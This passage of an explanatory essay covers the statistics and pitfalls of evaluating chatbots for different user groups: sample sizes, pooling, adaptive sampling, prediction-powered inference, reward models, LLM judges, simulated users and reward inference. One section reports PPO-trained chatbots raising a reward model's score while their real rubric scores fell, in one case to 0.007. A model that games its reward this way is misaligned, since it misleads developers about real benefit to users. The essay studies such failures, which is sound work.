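The second row can be much cheaper. If each person's answer counts for all three of their groups, and the evaluator recruits a balanced sample, about 3,500 comparisons cover the 22 groups. The cells don't allow this saving because nobody belongs to two of them. These prices leave out the platform's fee, the cost of running the chatbots and the difficulty of finding people in rare cells. A policy with adjustable weights on its objectives would also need a new test at each setting.

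A test with a 5-point margin of error can easily miss a preference that is 5 points above an even split. If people in a group choose A 55% of the time, a test with 384 comparisons will find a statistically significant lead only about half the time. Raising that chance to 80% takes about 780 comparisons. Measuring the difference between two groups to within 5 points takes about 768 comparisons from each, because both estimates contain error.

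The formula also assumes that every comparison is independent. Five comparisons from one person carry less information than one comparison from each of five people. If each person makes five comparisons and their answers have a correlation of 0.2, the evaluator needs 1.8 times as many comparisons, or about 690. Repeated answers help show whether individuals have lasting preferences, but they are an inefficient way to estimate a group's average. The analysis also has to account for the repetition. *Cluster-Robust Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) warns that when data come in clusters, standard confidence intervals for combining human and automatic labels contain the true value far less often than they should.

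### Intersecting groups

HUMAINE had far fewer than 384 comparisons per pair in each cell. Its median cell contained 105 comparisons, spread over all 378 pairs, and 47% of cells had fewer than 100. Some combinations were rare even when the researchers crossed only two traits. For example, Black supporters of Reform UK supplied 26 comparisons. Even if all 26 had been between the same two chatbots, the margin of error would have been 19 points.

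Petrova and colleagues therefore assumed that the effects of different traits add together. In their statistical model, being over 55 changes a person's preferences by the same amount whatever their politics. They checked this by adding the separate effects of two traits on the tie rate and comparing the sum with the tie rate for people who had both. Among Americans, adding the effects left 7% of the variation between combinations of age and politics unexplained. Among Britons, it left 35% unexplained for age and politics and 50% for politics and ethnicity, where the largest discrepancy was 8.5 percentage points.

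Some of the British discrepancy is probably noise, since a tie rate of 11% measured on 26 comparisons has a standard error of about 6 points. A more basic problem with the check is that tie rates measure how decisive people were, not which chatbot they chose. Young and old Conservatives could prefer opposite chatbots and still declare ties equally often. The additive assumption may be unavoidable with so little data, but the study doesn't establish that it holds for preferences.

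### False alarms

Testing 22 groups on five dimensions takes 110 tests. If no group really differs from the rest and the evaluator uses the usual 5% threshold, about 5 or 6 of those tests will still show a difference. Testing the 96 cells would take 480 tests and produce about 24 false alarms. Merging the pilot's qualities into a few dimensions reduced the number of false alarms, since testing all 30 qualities in every group would have produced about 33.

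The false alarms tend to cluster because the same people rate all five dimensions. An unlucky sample can make a group look different on three or four dimensions at once, and an evaluator could easily mistake that for evidence of a real difference.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. For 110 tests, a difference must then be about 3.5 standard errors from zero instead of 1.96, and keeping the original 5-point margin takes about 1,230 comparisons per group. Without the extra data, the evaluator would miss real failures. Screening at 5% and then retesting whatever stands out on new participants is often cheaper. If there are no real differences, the screen produces 5.5 false alarms on average, and about 0.3 remain after the retest.

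Rankings need a similar correction because they depend on many comparisons at once. In *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback*, Sargent, Sun and colleagues (2026) estimate how the errors in the score differences are correlated, simulate the largest error, and make every confidence interval wide enough to allow for it. They then count each model's clear wins and losses to find its possible ranks. Among 28 chatbots, one that clearly loses to two others and clearly beats 15 could rank anywhere from 3rd to 13th. Ranges can be very wide. In October 2026, the highest-ranked model on the mathematics leaderboard of Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, had a range of 1st to 29th. Separate rankings for each group of users would rest on fewer votes.

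### What partial pooling can hide

Partial pooling is the cheapest of the economies, since it needs no more participants. It combines a group's own result with the overall result and gives the group's result a weight of

$$w = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + s^2},$$

where τ is the typical difference between groups and *s* is the standard error of this group's result. Suppose A wins 55% of comparisons overall and groups typically differ by 3 points. One unusual group strongly dislikes A, which wins only 35% of the time there. If the group's sample happens to show exactly 35%, this simplified version of the calculation gives the following estimates.

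| Comparisons from the group | Weight on its own result | Estimated win rate for A |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 15% | 52% |
| 384 | 58% | 43% |
| 2,000 | 88% | 37% |

With 50 comparisons, the evaluator would conclude that the group slightly prefers A. The method assumes that large differences are rare. When they are, it reduces the average error across groups, partly by allowing larger errors for the exceptions. Those are the groups that an evaluator testing each preference separately most needs to find. Publishing each group's unpooled result and sample size beside the pooled estimate would let readers notice a gap like the one in the first row.

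### Adaptive sampling

Choosing comparisons adaptively also saves money, because an evaluator learns little from showing people two chatbots when the winner is already clear. Sargent and colleagues measured the gain in a simulation that used real responses from ten language models, with a reward model in place of human voters. After 10,000 comparisons chosen at random, the evaluator correctly certified the best model in 38% of trials. Concentrating the comparisons on models that might still be the best raised this to 52%.

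But adaptive data can give wrong answers if the evaluator analyses them like a random sample. When the Bradley-Terry formula fits imperfectly, the ranking depends on which pairs appear most often. The standard correction weights each comparison by one divided by its probability of selection, so a pair with a 1% chance counts ten times as much as one with a 10% chance. The next table, from the same simulation, shows how often a 90% confidence interval contained the true score difference, for whichever of the 45 differences was contained least often.

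| Rule for choosing pairs | Without weights | With weights |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly among the five current leaders | 40% | 88% |
| Mostly between models with close scores | 50% | 87% |
| Arena's 2024 rule | 88% | 88% |
| A version of Arena's 2025 rule | 72% | 88% |

The correction works only if the platform records each pair's probability of selection and keeps it above zero. Sargent and colleagues cite HUMAINE as an example of adaptive collection, though they did not test its intervals. Petrova and colleagues describe a statistical model without the correction's weights, so its rankings depend more on how well its formula describes people's choices.

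An algorithm designed to find the best chatbot overall will stop showing people the one in twelfth place, even if that chatbot is a small group's favourite. HUMAINE avoids this by running a separate tournament for each group, but must then estimate each group's ranking from scratch.

### Combining a few human labels with many automatic ones

An LLM judge, a language model standing in for a human one, can label thousands of comparisons cheaply, but with errors. Prediction-powered inference uses a small human sample to measure those errors and correct for them. In its simplest form, the estimate is

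$$\underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(\tilde{x}_i)}_{\text{judge's average on many comparisons}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(y_i - f(x_i)\big)}_{\text{average human-judge difference}},$$

where *f* is the judge's label and *y* is the human one. Say the judge prefers A in 62% of 10,000 comparisons. On another 100 comparisons labelled by both, it prefers A 60% of the time and people do so 51% of the time. The judge is 9 points too favourable, so the corrected estimate is 53%.

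A bad judge doesn't bias this estimate, because the correction removes its average error. But it makes the estimate less precise, so later versions multiply the judge's labels by a factor λ that shrinks towards zero when those labels are uninformative. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) shows that, when automatic labels are plentiful, the share of human labels saved is about the square of the correlation between human and automatic scores. The paper studies machine translation, but the same algebra applies to choices between two chatbots. If people and the judge each pick A half the time, the savings are as follows.

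| Judge agrees with a person's choice | Correlation | Human labels saved | Comparisons needed instead of 384 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.2 | 4% | 369 |
| 70% | 0.4 | 16% | 323 |
| 80% | 0.6 | 36% | 246 |
| 90% | 0.8 | 64% | 138 |

Disagreement between people limits these savings. If two people agree on 73% of comparisons, as the InstructGPT contractors did, even a judge that predicted exactly how opinion divided on every comparison could save only 46%. Xu and Sun (2026), in *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?*, observe that gains in practice are often small or negligible. Sargent and colleagues found a larger gain in their simulation, where adding a judge raised the rate of certifying the best model from 52% to 74%. But they had tuned the judge's scale to match their simulated voters, who were more consistent than real people because they always preferred the response with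 the higher reward score unless the scores were nearly equal.

When a test covers separate groups, the judge has to agree with people within each group, whatever its overall accuracy. A judge that agrees with younger people 80% of the time and older people 60% of the time saves 36% of the labels for younger people but only 4% for older people, so panels of older people would remain almost as expensive as before. Xu and Sun propose using predictions only in the regions of the data where they are informative. In one of their examples, predictions have no overall correlation with the truth because a positive correlation in one half of the data cancels a negative one in the other. Standard methods gain nothing from these predictions, but using the predictions from only one half reduces the error.

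Borrowing the correction itself from another group is riskier. If the judge overrates A by 9 points for the majority but not for a minority, applying the majority's correction to the minority introduces a 9-point error. Emmenegger, Stahler and Podimata (2026) describe a safer way to share information in *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research*. They use labels from all the other groups or tasks to learn a curve that predicts human scores from the judge's scores. They then correct the result using only the target group's own labels, so a poor curve makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it.

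Emmenegger and colleagues' main test used answers that three language models from 2024 or earlier had given to 186 election questions, sometimes after the user mentioned a race or a political party. Pairing these identities within each model gave 72 comparisons of how similar in meaning the two sets of answers were. For each comparison, they collected human ratings for 40 of the 186 answer pairs, from five people per pair. That took 14,400 ratings from 5,760 Prolific participants, paid about $9 an hour. Sharing information between comparisons gave narrower confidence intervals than treating each one separately.

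This is limited evidence about groups of users, because the identities were ones mentioned to the language models and the study didn't compare the preferences of raters from different groups. The researchers also couldn't check whether the intervals from human ratings were correct, since nobody had rated all 186 pairs. To have known right answers, they repeated the analysis with a second language model supplying the "human" labels, and found that intervals based on very small samples were too narrow. Much of the problem came from choosing λ and estimating the error with the same few labels, and fixing λ at 1 helped. They also proved that, in large samples, the shared curve adds nothing to what choosing λ already achieves if it is a straight line.

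The judge must also not have learned from the labels used to check it. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) explains that reusing the same data makes the judge's errors look too small and the confidence intervals too narrow. The two sets of comparisons must also come from the same population, as *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) states. A correction learned from paid participants chatting about sport may not apply to judgments of real users' conversations about debt.

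Some human testing is always necessary. Sargent and colleagues prove that if the chance of showing people a particular pair shrinks to zero, no well-behaved method can estimate that pair's win rate at the usual speed, because human choices vary in ways that no judge can predict. Testers also can't correct a judge's errors for a group that supplied no labels.

### What no panel reaches

Census weights cannot compensate for groups with no participants. HUMAINE covered two wealthy, mainly English-speaking countries, and its youngest participants were 18. It didn't sample by gender, education or income, so it couldn't have detected the harm to low-income students in the Pell Grant example unless that harm varied with age, ethnicity or politics. Weighting also assumes that the people over 55 who take paid online studies want the same things from a chatbot as other people over 55.

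Groups defined by a goal are even harder to recruit. For example, the census doesn't count people who privately want a chatbot to tell them they were right. An evaluator could ask participants about this at the start of a session, but some would deny it and others might not know they want it.

Letting participants choose their own topics makes conversations natural but leaves gaps. According to an automatic classification, 71.5% of HUMAINE's conversations were requests for information and 10.5% sought personal advice. Only 2.2% sought help with a decision, or roughly 530 conversations, an average of five or six for each of the 96 cells. Participants might well avoid discussing sensitive problems, such as gambling, with a paid panel's chatbot. Assigned scenarios fill such gaps, but participants then judge advice on somebody else's problem, as InstructGPT's contractors did.

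A 15-minute session is also too short to show whether a cheerful manner becomes tiresome after a month, or whether a chatbot stays consistent over a long relationship. Preferences can change between tests too. Sargent and colleagues assume they stay fixed while the data accumulate, and leave shifting preferences to future work. If a group's support for A falls from 60% to 50% halfway through the year, the year's pooled comparisons will show 55%, which was never true. Newer data would fix this, but repeating the 96-cell test every three months would cost about £330,000 a year in participants' pay for a single pair of chatbots.

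## Replacing people with reward models, LLM judges and simulated users

Maintaining a human panel for every group is expensive, so developers often replace some or all of the panelists with models. The table lists the usual substitutes.

| Substitute | What it receives | What it returns | What would validate it for a group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | A prompt and a response | A score | The group's members choose the responses it scores higher |
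| LLM judge | Instructions, a prompt, one or two responses, and sometimes facts about a person | A verdict or rating, often with reasons | Its verdicts match those of the group's members on new responses |
| Simulated user | A persona and a goal, then the chatbot's messages | The user's next message, and sometimes a final rating | Chatbots succeed and fail with it as they do with the group's members |

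Agreement with the average rater doesn't validate any of them for a particular group, because it can hide large errors about a minority.

### ArmoRM's nineteen ratings

ArmoRM, the reward model that Tsoi and Dönmez used to score their policies, gives each response 19 separate ratings before combining them. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*. An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model reads the prompt and response, and a final layer converts its internal representation into ratings for qualities such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. The researchers fitted this layer to numerical ratings from eight datasets. The final score is

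$$R(x,y) = \sum_{i=1}^{19} g_i(x)\,\big(r_i(x,y) - \lambda_i\, r_{\text{verbosity}}(x,y)\big).$$

A small gating network that reads only the prompt produces the weights *g*, which are never negative and add up to 1. Safety should count heavily when a prompt could lead to a dangerous answer and very little when it is a request for help with algebra. The researchers trained the gating network on ten collections of pairwise choices, using the Bradley-Terry formula. Most of the ratings rose with verbosity, so the researchers set each λ to subtract just enough of the verbosity rating to remove that correlation on the UltraFeedback dataset.

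ArmoRM got 89.0 on RewardBench, a general test of whether reward models score the better of two responses higher. GPT-4 Turbo got 84.2 as a judge, and a reward model more than forty times ArmoRM's size got 89.3. But RewardBench treats the same response in each pair as better for everyone, so these scores don't measure how well ArmoRM matches any particular group's preferences.

The weights depend on the prompt, not the user. If the gating network put equal weight on candour and kindness for the essay from the first section, the blunt comment would score 0.55 and the gentle one 0.65, so ArmoRM would rank the gentle one higher even for the reader who cares mostly about candour. An evaluator could discard the gating network and apply each group's weights to the separate ratings, but would first have to learn those weights from the group. The ratings would still reflect the original annotators'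 idea of what counts as helpful.

### Testing reward models on personal preferences

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) is a test in which the correct answer depends on who is asking. Its 2,830 questions come from LaMP-QA, a dataset of real questions with each user's earlier posts. Each question has a rubric of about five points that the user wanted the answer to cover. A language model wrote one response to cover these points and another to avoid them, and a reward model gets the question right if it scores the first higher.

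Five annotators rated every response from 1 to 5. For how well they met the personal rubric, the chosen responses averaged 4.8 to 4.9 and the rejected ones about 1.5. Ma and colleagues say that the chosen and rejected responses have similar general quality, but the rejected ones also scored 0.4 to 0.7 points lower for helpfulness. The annotators judged against the written rubrics and were not the users who had asked the questions.

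| Scorer | Arts | Lifestyle | Society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.4% | 75.9% | 75.5% |
| InternLM2 reward model, 20 billion parameters | 63.2% | 67.3% | 67.1% |
| InternLM2 reward model, 7 billion | 66.0% | 71.7% | 75.0% |
| InternLM2 reward model, 1.8 billion | 48.5% | 59.0% | 55.8% |
| Classifier that counts function words such as "the" | 65.0% | 64.5% | 61.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, given the rubric | 97.8% | 99.1% | 98.6% |

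The best result without the rubric was 75.9%, and size had little consistent effect. The last row is an upper bound and shows that the pairs are easy to tell apart once the scorer is given the user's preferences.

The scorers in the first four rows received no information about the user, so they could not adapt to individual users. Their accuracy shows how often the response that suits one person is also the one that suits people in general, which is how Ma and colleagues explain results above 50%. The gap in helpfulness probably contributed too, and style may have as well, since the function-word classifier did nearly as well as some reward models, although it had the advantage of training on part of the benchmark. Rewording the responses changed the accuracy of six reward models by at most about 2 points, so these models were not relying mainly on exact wording.

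Adding a user's earlier posts to the input made ordinary reward models less accurate. Accuracy recovered, and often rose above the original level, when another model first turned the posts into a predicted rubric. Ma and colleagues also trained five kinds of personalised reward model and tested each in the three subject areas. A description of the user improved accuracy in 12 of the 15 combinations when they built on an 8-billion-parameter model, but in only 5 when they built on a 3-billion-parameter one.

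A reward model can pass this kind of test without being useful for training. To check for this, Ma and colleagues used six reward models to improve a small chatbot, and had Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct grade the results against each user's rubric. In one experiment, the reward model picked the best of 16 responses from the chatbot, and in the other, the chatbot was trained with PPO. The rank correlation between benchmark accuracy and success at these tasks was 0.26 for picking and 0.37 for training, compared with 0.03 to 0.14 for two older benchmarks. With only six models, a correlation would have to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant, though Ma and colleagues call their benchmark a faithful predictor. The InternLM2 model with 1.8 billion parameters had the lowest accuracy of the six but came second in both experiments.

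Developers can also choose the wrong thing to predict. *PersRM-R1* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trains a reward model to score how well a response matches samples of a person's writing. For most of its labels, the good example is another text by the same person, and the bad example is a text by someone else or by a language model. This is a reasonable test for a tool that drafts emails in the user's voice, but it doesn't show what the user likes to read, since somebody who writes long emails may want short answers.

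### Judges asked to predict real users

MyScholarQA is a research assistant that infers a user's profile from papers they select, proposes ways to tailor a report to that profile, then writes the report. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (Balepur, Hamada and colleagues, 2026) evaluated it with and without real people.

The test without people used synthetic users based on published authors' papers, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge. When shown a synthetic user's profile, the judge preferred the personalised proposals to generic ones more than 90% of the time. But in a small pilot with an early version, five real users liked the two kinds about equally often, roughly 60% of the time.

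The researchers then interviewed 21 computer scientists for 90 minutes each while they used the system on their own questions. The interviews produced 1,044 judgments, 73% of them favourable. The unfavourable ones revealed nine common faults that the automatic tests had missed, such as profiles that overstated a user's expertise and proposals that narrowed the report too much.

Balepur and colleagues tested whether LLM judges could find these faults when told what to look for. They grouped each output a user had disliked with two that the same user had liked, one of them chosen for its similar style. Always guessing "liked" would therefore be right about 67% of the time. They gave four judges a definition of the fault, six examples and the information the user had seen. None did significantly better than this baseline. Changing the number of examples or simply asking whether the user would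 be satisfied did not help.

Accuracy can understate a judge's usefulness here, because always guessing "liked" scores well without finding any faults. Suppose a judge flagged half of the disliked outputs and 30% of the liked ones. It would be only 63% accurate, compared with 67% for the constant guess. But 45% of the outputs it flagged would be disliked, compared with 33% overall, so a developer could still use it to decide which outputs to check first. The study also covers only one system and judges without special training. The larger worry is that few researchers look for such failures. Balepur and colleagues found that only two of 31 papers on personalisation from a leading 2025 conference included a study with real users.

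### Giving a judge one person's past decisions

A judge may do better if it can learn from the person it stands in for. *PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) had 32 trained annotators compare pairs of responses from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. Each of the two tasks had 21 annotators, ten of whom did both, and each annotator made 100 judgments per task, for a total of 4,200. Annotators could choose either response or stay neutral. They then watched a replay of their session and explained their decisions aloud.

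For each person, the researchers set aside 40 judgments as examples for the judge and tested it on the other 60. The judge first predicted whether the person would have a preference, then which response they would prefer. The researchers tested 64 set-ups, varying the model, the number of examples, and whether the examples included the person's explanations or a log of their clicks.

| Method | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
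|---|---|---|
| Random choice among three answers | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Judge without examples, average of four models | 45.2% | 49.6% |
| Judge with the person's examples, average of 64 set-ups | 48.0% | 51.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet without examples | 48.2% | 50.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, eight examples with explanations | 58.1% | 55.8% |

The average gains were 2.8 and 1.4 percentage points. The set-up that He and colleagues recommend gained 9.9 and 5.8 points, but they chose it using the same results, so its advantage would probably shrink on new data. Explanations helped most, and click logs tended to lower accuracy. Collecting an explanation took about five times as long as recording the clicks.

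Some of the improvement came from using the annotator's own examples. When the judge received another annotator's examples instead, it was 2.8 points less accurate on harmlessness and 4.4 points less accurate on helpfulness. But PersonaJudge did not significantly outperform the much simpler method of always guessing each person's most frequent answer. Evaluators should therefore include that method as a baseline before concluding that a judge has learned individual preferences.

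The judge did worst on the items where a person disagreed with most other annotators, which is where an evaluator most needs it. It gave that person's answer 37% of the time for harmlessness and 36% for helpfulness. He et al. point out that predicting the consensus would always be wrong on these items, while guessing at random would be right a third of the time. People who dissented more often were also harder to simulate on both tasks. Nobody knows how much better a judge could do, because the researchers did not ask anyone to judge the same pair twice.

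A panel of simulated judges can closely match average human ratings even if its members don't disagree in the ways people do. In *Beyond a Single Judge*, Wu, Luo and colleagues (2026) created 1,000 personas and had panels of five rate 7,000 screenshots of software interfaces. The panels' ratings had a correlation of 0.92 with the average of five human ratings per screenshot, compared with 0.72 for a single judge. Personas with more and less technical skill ranked the designs differently on how much control they gave the user. Wu and colleagues present this as real disagreement between user groups, but they didn't compare it with ratings from people with different levels of technical skill, so the personas may have disagreed in ways that actual users do not.

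### Stereotyped personas and agreeable simulated users

Simulated groups often differ from one another much more than real groups do. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) compared simulated survey answers with real ones from the General Social Survey, an American opinion survey. Political views explained about 10% of the variation in attitudes to gender roles in the real answers, but 60% to 69% in the simulated ones. For confidence in banks, they explained about 1.5% of the variation in the real answers and as much as 67% in the simulated ones.

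*When Synthetic Users Fail* presents this as the opposite of the common worry that models flatten the differences between groups. *Veracity labels flip the emotional tone of language models* (2026) reviews work by other researchers who have argued that simulation makes the members of each group too alike. Simulation can exaggerate the differences between groups and make each group's members too alike at the same time. Suppose there are equal numbers of liberals and conservatives, and 34% of one group and 66% of the other agree with a statement.

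| Population | Agreement in the two groups | Variation explained by politics | Two members of the same group disagree | Agreement overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 34% and 66% | 10% | 45% | 50% |
| Simulated people | 10% and 90% | 64% | 18% | 50% |

The simulation gets the overall average exactly right, but it exaggerates the difference between the groups and removes most of the variety within them. An evaluator who used it to test a chatbot would conclude that conservatives need one kind of answer and liberals another, and would miss the third of each group who disagree with the rest.

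*How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (2026) proposes a better check, which is whether the pairs of groups that disagree most in real life are also furthest apart in the simulation. The check uses a correlation, so a simulation that made every difference five times too large would still get a perfect score. The evaluator also has to compare the real and simulated sizes of the differences, and the spread of answers within each group.

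Simulated users that hold whole conversations have other faults. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on 165 tasks from τ-bench, a test of AI customer-service agents. The simulators were too cooperative, wrote in much the same style and rarely showed realistic frustration or vagueness. As a result, agents completed more tasks with simulators than with people. The simulators also gave more favourable feedback than people did.

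*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) ran τ-bench's retail tasks with participants from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Simulated users made agents look too good on moderately difficult tasks and too bad on hard ones. They worked least well as substitutes for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English, so correcting the results with one overall adjustment would leave larger errors for these speakers.

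### Training and testing with related scorers

Developers can also overestimate a policy when they test it with a scorer similar to the one used to train it. Every scorer makes errors, and training favours responses that its scorer overrates as well as responses that are truly better. A test scorer with similar errors will overrate the same responses.

A simple model shows the size of the effect. Suppose a reward model's score is a user's true satisfaction plus an error, and the two are independent, normally distributed and equally variable. Moderate training raises the score by 1 point. Half of that rise, on average, is real satisfaction and half is error. A new scorer whose errors are unrelated to the first one's would report a gain of 0.5, which is correct. If the errors of the two scorers have a correlation ρ, the new scorer reports

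$$\frac{1+\rho}{2}$$

points. At ρ = 0.8 it reports 0.9, nearly twice the true gain. The second opinion seems to confirm the first, but mostly repeats its mistakes. For a group whose tastes the reward model ignored, the true gain could be zero or negative while both scorers reported success.

Two scorers are likely to make related errors, such as favouring long answers, if they come from the same base model or learned from the same preference data. A benchmark can have a similar problem if one of the scorers wrote the responses being judged. Ma and colleagues state in their main text that Gemini 3 Flash wrote the response pairs, but in an appendix that Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct generated the benchmark. Gemini 3 Flash was the most accurate scorer in their test, and it may have been judging its own responses.

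Their PPO experiment shows that training a chatbot against a reward model can lower its score on a separate check. Before training, the small chatbot scored 0.123 out of 1 on the arts rubrics. Without any training, using a reward model to pick the best of 16 responses raised the score for all six reward models, to between 0.150 and 0.203. Training the chatbot with PPO against the same reward models raised the score to about 0.3 for two of them and lowered it for the other four, in one case to 0.007. Ma and colleagues do not report the reward models' own scores, but PPO trains the chatbot to increase them, so a developer who looked only at those scores would probably have seen an improvement. The training used no KL penalty, so the drops may be larger than in ordinary practice.

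### Screening with substitutes

Defenders of substitutes reply that an imperfect test is still worth running if it costs almost nothing. *Proxy-Validated LLM UX Micro-Simulations* (2026), which uses simulated people to test software designs, presents its method as an aid to early decisions, not a replacement for human studies. Balepur and colleagues, despite their results, call synthetic tests and LLM judges "necessary but insufficient". This position is sound as long as developers use such tests to help reject models and treat a clean result as weak grounds for approving one. If a simulated user exposes a fault, someone can confirm it in a minute by reading the conversation. But however many agreeable simulated users find nothing, real users may still find plenty of faults, as they did with MyScholarQA.

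To get more than that from a substitute, the evaluator has to calibrate it on human labels from each group. Two hundred comparisons per group would measure a judge's agreement with that group to within about 6 percentage points if the true figure is around 70%. At HUMAINE's rate of £2.25 per comparison, 22 separately recruited groups would cost £9,900. The evaluator should compare the judge's agreement with the score from always guessing the group's most common answer, and with how often members of the group agree with one another. Some people should also answer the same question twice, because their consistency limits how well a judge can predict individuals.

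The report for each group should give the direction of the judge's errors as well as their number. Suppose a judge disagrees with people on 60 of 200 comparisons between chatbots A and B. If it wrongly favours A 30 times and B 30 times, its estimate of A's win rate is still correct. If all 60 errors favour A, the estimate is 30 points too high. The judge agrees with people 70% of the time in both cases, but it could be used to choose between the chatbots only in the first.

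Once the errors are known, the evaluator can use the judge where it is reliable and leave the other cases to people. The evaluator can look for uncertain cases by running the judge several times, swapping the order of the responses and rewording the instructions, to see whether its verdict changes. For example, a judge might give the same verdict every time on 600 of 1,000 comparisons and agree with a group's members on 85% of these. On the other 400, its verdict might change between runs and agree with them only 55% of the time. Sending those 400 to people would cost £900 and leave about 90 errors among the other 600. The evaluator has to check these rates separately in every group, because the judge's consistent verdicts may be right for one group but wrong for another.

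A judge that relies on stereotypes will often be consistently wrong. If it estimates that 90% of a group holds a view when only 66% do, rewording the question is unlikely to change its verdict. People should therefore also label a random sample of the cases where the verdict stays the same. A hundred of these labels would show whether the 85% agreement still holds, to within about 7 points. Prediction-powered inference also needs these labels, because the uncertain cases alone are not representative.

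The judge's calibration is valid only for responses similar to the ones people labelled. Further training changes what the policy writes, and if the judge or a closely related model supplies the reward, training moves the policy towards responses that the judge gets wrong. The evaluator then needs new human labels for the new policy's responses.

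## Explaining why a model serves one preference and fails another

Suppose a test shows that after fine-tuning, satisfaction fell from 0.70 to 0.60 among users over 55 and rose among everyone else. The developer could recruit older annotators, change the weight on an objective, shorten the answers or replace the judge. Each change would fix only some of the possible causes.

| Possible cause | What should also be true | Inexpensive check |
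|---|---|---|
| Few older people in the training data | The reward model mispredicts older people's choices, mainly where they differ from younger people's | Measure its accuracy on those comparisons |
| Conflict with another objective, such as safety | Ratings fell most on prompts where the safety reward favours a response that older users like less | Score the responses with each reward separately |
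| A surface feature, such as length | Older users rate answers of a given length as highly as before | Compare ratings of answers of similar length |
| A faulty judge | Older people's own ratings have not fallen | Ask older people to rate a sample |

The evaluator should check the judge first, because if older people's own ratings haven't fallen, there is nothing else to explain.

An evaluator can check for a length effect using only the existing ratings. Suppose older users give short answers 0.75 on average and long ones 0.55, both before and after fine-tuning, while the share of long answers rises from 25% to 75%. Their average rating falls from 0.70 to 0.60, even though they rate each kind of answer the same as before. Long answers may also contain more warnings or jargon, so to test length separately, the evaluator should shorten some of them without changing the content and ask older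 users to rate both versions.

A shortage of older annotators does harm only where their preferences differ from other people's. The shortage is also hard to check for, because most datasets don't record who made each choice. Of the four public datasets that *PEARL* (2026) compares, PRISM records users' identities and traits, but Chatbot Arena, UltraFeedback and Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data do not.

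Even when a model does worse for people with a recorded trait, that trait may not be the cause. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova, 2026) found that reward models did much worse on unseen choices by Community Alignment participants with at most a secondary education. These participants did not differ from the others in English proficiency or in the topics they discussed. But nearly all came from a second wave of recruitment, which the dataset's creators ran to include more people with less education. The data therefore can't separate the effect of education from that of the recruitment wave.

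Two causes can also work together. For example, training may reward long answers because the data include too few of the older people who dislike them. In that case, either recruiting older annotators or penalising length could prevent the drop.

### Inferring the reward from behaviour

An evaluator can use inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) to look for a reward that would explain a model's behaviour. The evaluator collects responses to the same prompts from the base model and the trained model, then fits a reward function that scores the trained model's responses higher. If the fitted reward rises with length while older users tend to choose shorter answers, the evaluator can test whether the model serves those users poorly because its answers are too long.

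Many rewards fit the same behaviour. If the trained model's answers are always 100 words longer than the base model's and always contain one more example, a reward for length and a reward for examples explain the change equally well. The size of the reward is also uncertain, because doubling both every reward and β, the strength of the KL penalty, produces the same policy.

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) also cannot separate the preferences of different groups if the policy had no information about the user. Such a policy responds to the average reward across groups, so the evaluator must learn each group's preferences from the group's members.

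In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) showed in practice that different rewards can fit the same behaviour. They trained two small language models to write less toxic text, then used inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) to infer the reward. The fitting process made 60 passes over the data and produced a reward function after each one. For the smaller model, eight of these functions classified text about equally well, but some mainly penalised toxic text and others mainly rewarded harmless text. Joselowitz and colleagues suggest that such variants reflect different human preferences. The experiment doesn't support this, because the variants all came from a single fitting process, not from different people.

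### Keeping a distribution over rewards

Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, estimate how plausible each possible reward is instead of choosing one. They represent a response *o* by a list of numbers φ(*o*) taken from a language model, and its reward is the sum of these numbers multiplied by weights θ. Given pairs of responses, where *o*⁺ comes from the trained model and *o*⁻ from the base model, the plausibility of a set of weights is

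$$p(\theta \mid D) \;\propto\; p(\theta)\prod_i \sigma\big(\alpha\,\theta^{\top}[\phi(o_i^+) - \phi(o_i^-)]\big).$$

The first factor is a bell curve centred on zero, which expresses the initial assumption that no feature matters more than another. Each pair of responses then lowers the plausibility of weights that score the base model's response higher than the other. The constant α sets how much each pair counts. Bou and colleagues divide the pairs into five rounds and use each round's result as the starting point for the next.

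One study audited models with up to 8 billion parameters that were trained with PPO to avoid toxic text. The reward came from a toxicity classifier. For the largest model, the inferred reward favoured the trained model's response in 77% of test pairs. On a separate helpfulness task, the figure was 73%.

The inferred rewards were also used to retrain a 1-billion-parameter base model. With the reward from the first round, the model learned to avoid toxic words by writing fragments such as "Edit. And". With the rewards from later rounds, it wrote fluently and became about as harmless as a model trained with the original classifier.

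When the researchers added irrelevant keywords to some prompts, the inferred reward became less certain about the responses. Ranking responses by this uncertainty separated those whose prompts had added keywords from the rest with an AUC of 0.86 to 0.88, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Ranking them by a toxicity score was barely better than guessing.

The evidence that five rounds resolve the ambiguity is weaker. Bou and colleagues measure the spread of the distribution by its log-determinant, which was −196 after one round and −897 after five. They call this a dramatic reduction, but the measure adds up the uncertainty in all the weights. Llama-3.2-1B, the model in this comparison, represents text with 2,048 numbers, so the variance of a typical weight fell by about 29%.

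Their calculation also treats the weights as independent, so it cannot show that a higher weight on length and a lower weight on examples would together fit the data equally well. Approximations of this kind tend to understate uncertainty. Dividing the same data into rounds would make no difference in an exact calculation, so some of the narrowing may come from the approximation.

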